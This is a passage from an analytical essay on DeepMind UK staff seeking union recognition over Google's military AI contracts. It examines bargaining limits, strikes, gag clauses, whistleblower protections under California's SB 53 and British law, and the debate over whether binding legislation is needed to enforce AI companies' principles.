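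Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026) reported that on 20 May DeepMind declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered talks through a public mediation body. John Chadfield of the Communication Workers Union later complained that managers had left the talks to human resources staff, who treated them as "an administrative box-ticking exercise". DeepMind spokesperson Tom Hewett said the company had listened to employees on both sides of the question and had "acted in good faith from the outset".

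On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that settles disputes over union recognition. If the committee finds that the unions have enough support, it can trigger a ballot whose result would legally bind DeepMind. Bot Mutiny reports that roughly 1,000 people in product-focused roles would qualify, and that organisers expect the vote in the coming months. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Google has also agreed to let another union, Prospect, recruit in its British offices, after a new law gave unions a right to enter workplaces.

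Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number of eligible staff at 1,200 and says the organisers hope more than half will vote. If exactly half voted, 301 votes would win. The union would then have the right to negotiate for everyone, but managers would notice that three-quarters of the office had not voted for it.

### What recognition could win

The organisers want Google to withdraw from its contracts with the American and Israeli militaries, but union recognition would not give them the power to insist on it. Steinhorn reports that DeepMind's lawyers argue a union could bargain only over holiday pay and hours, which is close to the legal minimum. When British law forces an employer to recognise a union, the employer must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays. It can refuse to negotiate over anything else, and even on pay it does not have to give in. The Pentagon's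 contract is also with Google in the United States, where most of the company's staff would have no vote in London.

A right to refuse particular projects is a more realistic aim. The organisers want it to cover technology that would help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or carry out surveillance. DeepMind could grant this right without breaking a contract, and might prefer it to losing people who are hard to replace. The right closely resembles the protection Turner wrote into the Framework for staff on projects where leaders had overruled an objection. But a union would back a signed agreement, and officials such as Chadfield, who do not work for Google, could complain publicly.

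Striking is the obvious way for employees to put pressure on the labs. Liguori, who worked on the union drive before she resigned, told Steinhorn that systems like Gemini need constant maintenance and that the companies "cannot afford strikes", though she did not think one was close. She is probably right about Google's commercial products. But if Google supplies Gemini to the Pentagon on isolated servers, those copies would keep running during a strike, and the only effect on the Pentagon might be a delay in getting the next version.

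British law would also limit a strike, because it protects strikers only in disputes about matters such as their own terms of employment. A strike to make Google cancel a Pentagon contract could easily fall outside that protection, but one for a right to refuse military work would be more likely to qualify.

Even so, a union would reduce the uncertainty about colleagues' commitment that made Turner distrust large coalitions. Staff could vote in a secret ballot and learn from the published result how many colleagues agree, without anyone having to go first. Google would also care if 1,000 people in one office stopped work on the same day, which they could do without resigning.

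Liguori also argues that regulation of AI will fail unless workers have the power to speak, because they see the technology change before anyone else. One current employee saw a need to hurry because, as AI takes over more research, companies will be able to claim that researchers are replaceable too.

### Who may speak

DeepMind's employment contracts have made it difficult for staff to speak out. When Liguori resigned, she published the terms of her contract, which barred employees from ever criticising the company. Wilkins (2026), in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, describes growing frustration among London staff at such limits. Liguori broke her agreement, and according to Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, her resignation led Google to reverse its position on silencing former employees. Steinhorn reports that the company is looking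 to amend existing contracts. This is the clearest concession any of the Google resignations has won, though it may benefit employees who leave later more than it did Liguori.

Permission to criticise does not amount to protection for disclosing evidence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects some whistleblowers at companies that build frontier models, but it would give almost no protection to someone objecting to a lawful military contract. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk". The term roughly means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage, and it excludes lawful activity of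 the federal government. California's general whistleblower law would not help more, because it protects people who report or refuse to take part in breaches of the law.

An employee might do better by reporting that Google had broken its own safety rules, because SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. If Google had promised to monitor Gemini's chain of thought in all its deployments, and then deployed the model where nobody could monitor it, a safety researcher could have a protected complaint. The protection would cover a complaint to managers or the authorities, but not to a newspaper.

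British law is somewhat broader. It can protect a worker who discloses information about a danger to anyone's health or safety, including people abroad, unless the disclosure is itself a crime, as it could be with official secrets. Because the law covers only disclosures of information, a London engineer with evidence that Gemini was misidentifying targets might qualify, but one who only had a moral objection to Google supplying armies would not.

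Turner's Framework would fill some of this gap by letting any AI employee report a suspected breach of its two rules, anonymously if they wished, even when the use was legal. The company would promise not to retaliate. But an employee whom Google punished anyway could cite only the company's own policy, so such a channel works better when backed by a law or a union agreement. Whistleblowing in general needs both insiders to report and outsiders with the power to act on what they report.

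### Petitions and laws

Readers of Turner's essay on LessWrong disagreed about what his failure shows. One said it would become a "marquee anecdote" for pessimism about governance, because Turner had done everything anyone could ask and institutions had refused him in a dozen ways. Another replied that none of this was enforced governance, and that the failure of Turner's petition was a reason to be pessimistic about petitions and to put more effort into laws.

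The pessimist's defender, a reader with some legal training, answered that laws can fall short too. Companies that dump chemicals in rivers may face no penalty until after years of trials and appeals. A ban on autonomous weapons backed by a fine of 10% of revenue would be excellent but has no chance in the current political climate. The reader also knew of no common-law theory that lets a state sue someone for changing their mind, which would be an obstacle to a seemingly more modest law fining companies that abandon their published principles. The reader thought "petition" understated Turner's request, since the Framework contained mechanisms to hold DeepMind to commitments it had already made.

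The reader who blamed the lack of legal force has the stronger argument. Nobody at Google had a legal duty to listen to Turner, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would behave under such a duty. The Framework's mechanisms don't change that, because Google never adopted them and could have repealed them if it had. The point about changing one's mind is partly wrong, since American regulators do punish companies that break published promises to consumers, such as privacy policies. But that would not have mattered much here, because Google removed its promises on weapons and surveillance more than a year before it signed the contract, so it had little to fear from a law against breaking them.

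The case for legislation would hold even if Google had behaved well. Tech Policy Press makes that case using Anthropic, which kept to its red lines. It argues that a new chief executive or board could quietly revise them, and the public would have no recourse. Anthropic has already loosened its main safety policy, and its co-founder Jared Kaplan explained that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". The article adds that a company with public shareholders has a duty to them that discourages expensive principles. That goes a little too far, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and its directors may weigh its mission against profit, though they may also decide that the mission requires the money.

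Unlike a company rule, a law would bind xAI and OpenAI as well as Google, so a competitor could no longer take work that a more careful company had turned down. Turner wrote the Framework so that such a law could replace its rules. If Congress set binding standards with independent enforcement, the chief scientist and five of the seven members could retire the matching rule, provided they agreed the statute was at least as strict.

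Even if a law were passed, outsiders could not tell whether the military was obeying it on networks they cannot see. The Toda Peace Institute proposes that legislators create independent technical review bodies with security clearances, which could check that the safeguards in a contract work in classified use. It also wants AI companies to publish which safeguards each government contract includes and which they have waived. This proposal depends least on people inside the labs, but an inspector checking whether Google had loosened a filter would still have to ask the engineers who maintain it, and they would need to be free to answer.
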